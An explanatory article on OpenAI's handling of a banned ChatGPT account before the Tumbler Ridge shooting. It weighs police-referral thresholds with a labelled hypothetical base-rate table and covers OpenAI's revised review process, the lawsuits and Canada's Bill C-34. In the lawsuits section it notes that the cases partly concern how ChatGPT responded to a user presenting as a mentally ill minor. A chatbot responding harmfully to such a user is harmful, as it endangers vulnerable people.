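The best argument for OpenAI's decision is that very few of the many people who write about violence commit it. Novelists, gamers, frightened students and people in a mental health crisis can all have conversations that look alarming. Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, called reporting every suspicion "just not workable" in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026).

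A base-rate calculation with hypothetical numbers shows the size of the problem. Suppose that in one year OpenAI's reviewers look at 100,000 users who have written about violence, and 10 of those users will go on to commit a serious attack. Under a strict threshold, the reviewers refer three of the 10 future attackers and 0.1% of everyone else. Under a lower threshold, they refer eight of the attackers and 5% of everyone else.

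| | Strict threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Future attackers referred | 3 | 8 |
| Other people referred | 100 | 5,000 |
| Other people referred for each attacker | 33 | 625 |
| Attacks prevented if police stop half of those they hear about | 1.5 | 4 |

The lower threshold prevents 2.5 more attacks and adds 4,900 false referrals, or 1,960 for each extra attack prevented. Many people would accept this tradeoff if a false referral meant a short, polite phone call, but they might not if it meant armed officers at a suicidal teenager's door or a police record that lasted for years. The table also leaves out users who may stop mentioning violent thoughts to ChatGPT because they expect it to report them, including those it could have directed to help.

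The police also have limited time. If 50 times as many referrals meant they stopped only a fifth of the attacks they heard about, the lower threshold would prevent 1.6 attacks, almost the same number as the strict one. The result also depends on the base rate. If only one of the 100,000 users were a future attacker, each threshold would produce about ten times as many false referrals for each attacker it found.

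Investigating more closely before any referral could improve the tradeoff. Suppose specialists examined everyone above the lower threshold and referred six of the eight future attackers and a tenth of the others. The police would receive 506 referrals, with about 83 false ones for each attacker. If they still stopped half of the attackers referred to them, they would prevent three attacks. But more OpenAI employees would have to read the private conversations of thousands of people who had done nothing wrong.

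Hindsight makes any lower threshold look better than it would have looked in June 2025. We now know which account belonged to an attacker, but the reviewers saw it among others that may have been just as alarming. To judge their decision fairly, we would need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI banned that year and what those users went on to do. British Columbia claims in its lawsuit that one phone call to the RCMP "could have prevented the tragedy", but whether it would have depends on what the police would have found and what the law would have let them do.

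This is an argument against referring everyone who writes about violence, but it doesn't justify the old threshold. OpenAI had already reviewed this account and considered referring it, so the relevant comparison is with the other accounts that came as close to a referral, and there are presumably far fewer of those.

### How OpenAI changed its standard

By late February 2026, OpenAI no longer required a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before it would refer an account. O'Leary wrote that under the revised criteria the company would refer the June 2025 account if it were discovered today. That is an admission that the earlier criteria were why the account was not referred, although OpenAI already knew what the user had done when it made this assessment.

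OpenAI had started revising the criteria with mental health, behavioural and police experts "several months" before the letter, so the looser criteria may have been in use before the attack. If so, applying them to accounts OpenAI had banned earlier in 2025 could have identified this one in time. A company that lowers a threshold for a severe harm should also recheck its recent near misses, which are few enough to make this practical.

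O'Leary also promised a direct contact with Canadian police, periodic checks of the automated systems' violence thresholds, and better detection of banned users who return, with priority for the most dangerous.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes the process since then:

1. Classifiers, reasoning models and other tools flag an account or conversation.
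2. A trained reviewer reads it in context, including surrounding conversations and patterns over time.
3. If there are signs of serious real-world harm, a more detailed investigation assesses the risk using structured criteria.
4. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk".

The third step resembles the specialist investigation in the example. The standard in the fourth step still includes the word "imminent", although OpenAI has changed what counts as evidence of imminence. A reviewer could still decide that a credible danger with no sign of urgency does not meet the standard.

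OpenAI has also added milder responses than calling the police. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may receive an alert if reviewers see signs of acute distress. In April, OpenAI was preparing a similar option that would let adults name a trusted contact. A mistaken alert does less harm than a mistaken police visit, so OpenAI can justify sending one on weaker evidence. The alerts work only if the user or a parent has set them up.

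Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in the spring. The German broadcaster DW quoted him as saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement".

### The lawsuits

Victims' families, survivors and witnesses are suing OpenAI and Altman in California. Thirty new plaintiffs joined in September, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new claims, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province filed its own suit later that month.

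OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. According to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026), the company points out in its motions that the case involves local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. A referral might or might not have led to action in these same areas.

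On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that the attacker's ChatGPT conversations be released on December 8, except those about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had wanted to keep them all sealed. According to the ruling, a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to a user who presented herself as a minor with mental health problems, so the cases are about what the chatbot wrote as well as what OpenAI didn't report. Readers should be able to learn from the conversations how specific the warning signs were, but not how many other users wrote similar things and never hurt anyone.

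### Canada's proposed threshold

paNOW, a Saskatchewan news site, reported that two weeks after the attack, Eby asked the federal government for a legal threshold for when AI companies should go to the police, one that would also protect them from privacy complaints if they did. The government introduced House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) on June 10. The bill had not become law by early December, when a parliamentary committee was still hearing witnesses. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that the responsible minister, Marc Miller, cited Tumbler Ridge when he defended the bill before the committee.

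The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission and require it to issue guidelines on when companies should notify the RCMP. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone killing or seriously injuring another person. This standard keeps OpenAI's severity condition but requires much less evidence and does not require imminence. If the guidelines called for reporting everything that met this standard, they could produce the large number of referrals shown in the hypothetical table. The Commission may well set a higher bar, because it would have to take privacy and freedom of expression into account.

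The bill also has a rule that applies without a referral. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, the chatbot must immediately stop the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. Applying this rule by mistake does little more than interrupt the user.

An Epoch Times commentary, carried on the website of the advocacy group JCCF, argues that the bill's unclear duties and fines of up to 3% of global revenue would push companies to report excessively. However, the bill itself doesn't require companies to notify the police or search for harmful content. Later regulations could still add duties concerning users who express violent intentions, and a cautious company might report more than the guidelines call for.

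Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, argued in March that legislation should start with full disclosure of companies' safety policies and how they enforce them. Bill C-34 would partly do this by requiring chatbot companies to disclose any criteria they use for notifying the police, and to tell the Commission how many notifications they made and in what circumstances. The bill doesn't require them to report how many users they considered notifying the police about but didn't, or how many notifications turned out to be groundless. Regulations could add both figures, and the Commission would need them to work out whether a company's threshold was too high or too low.
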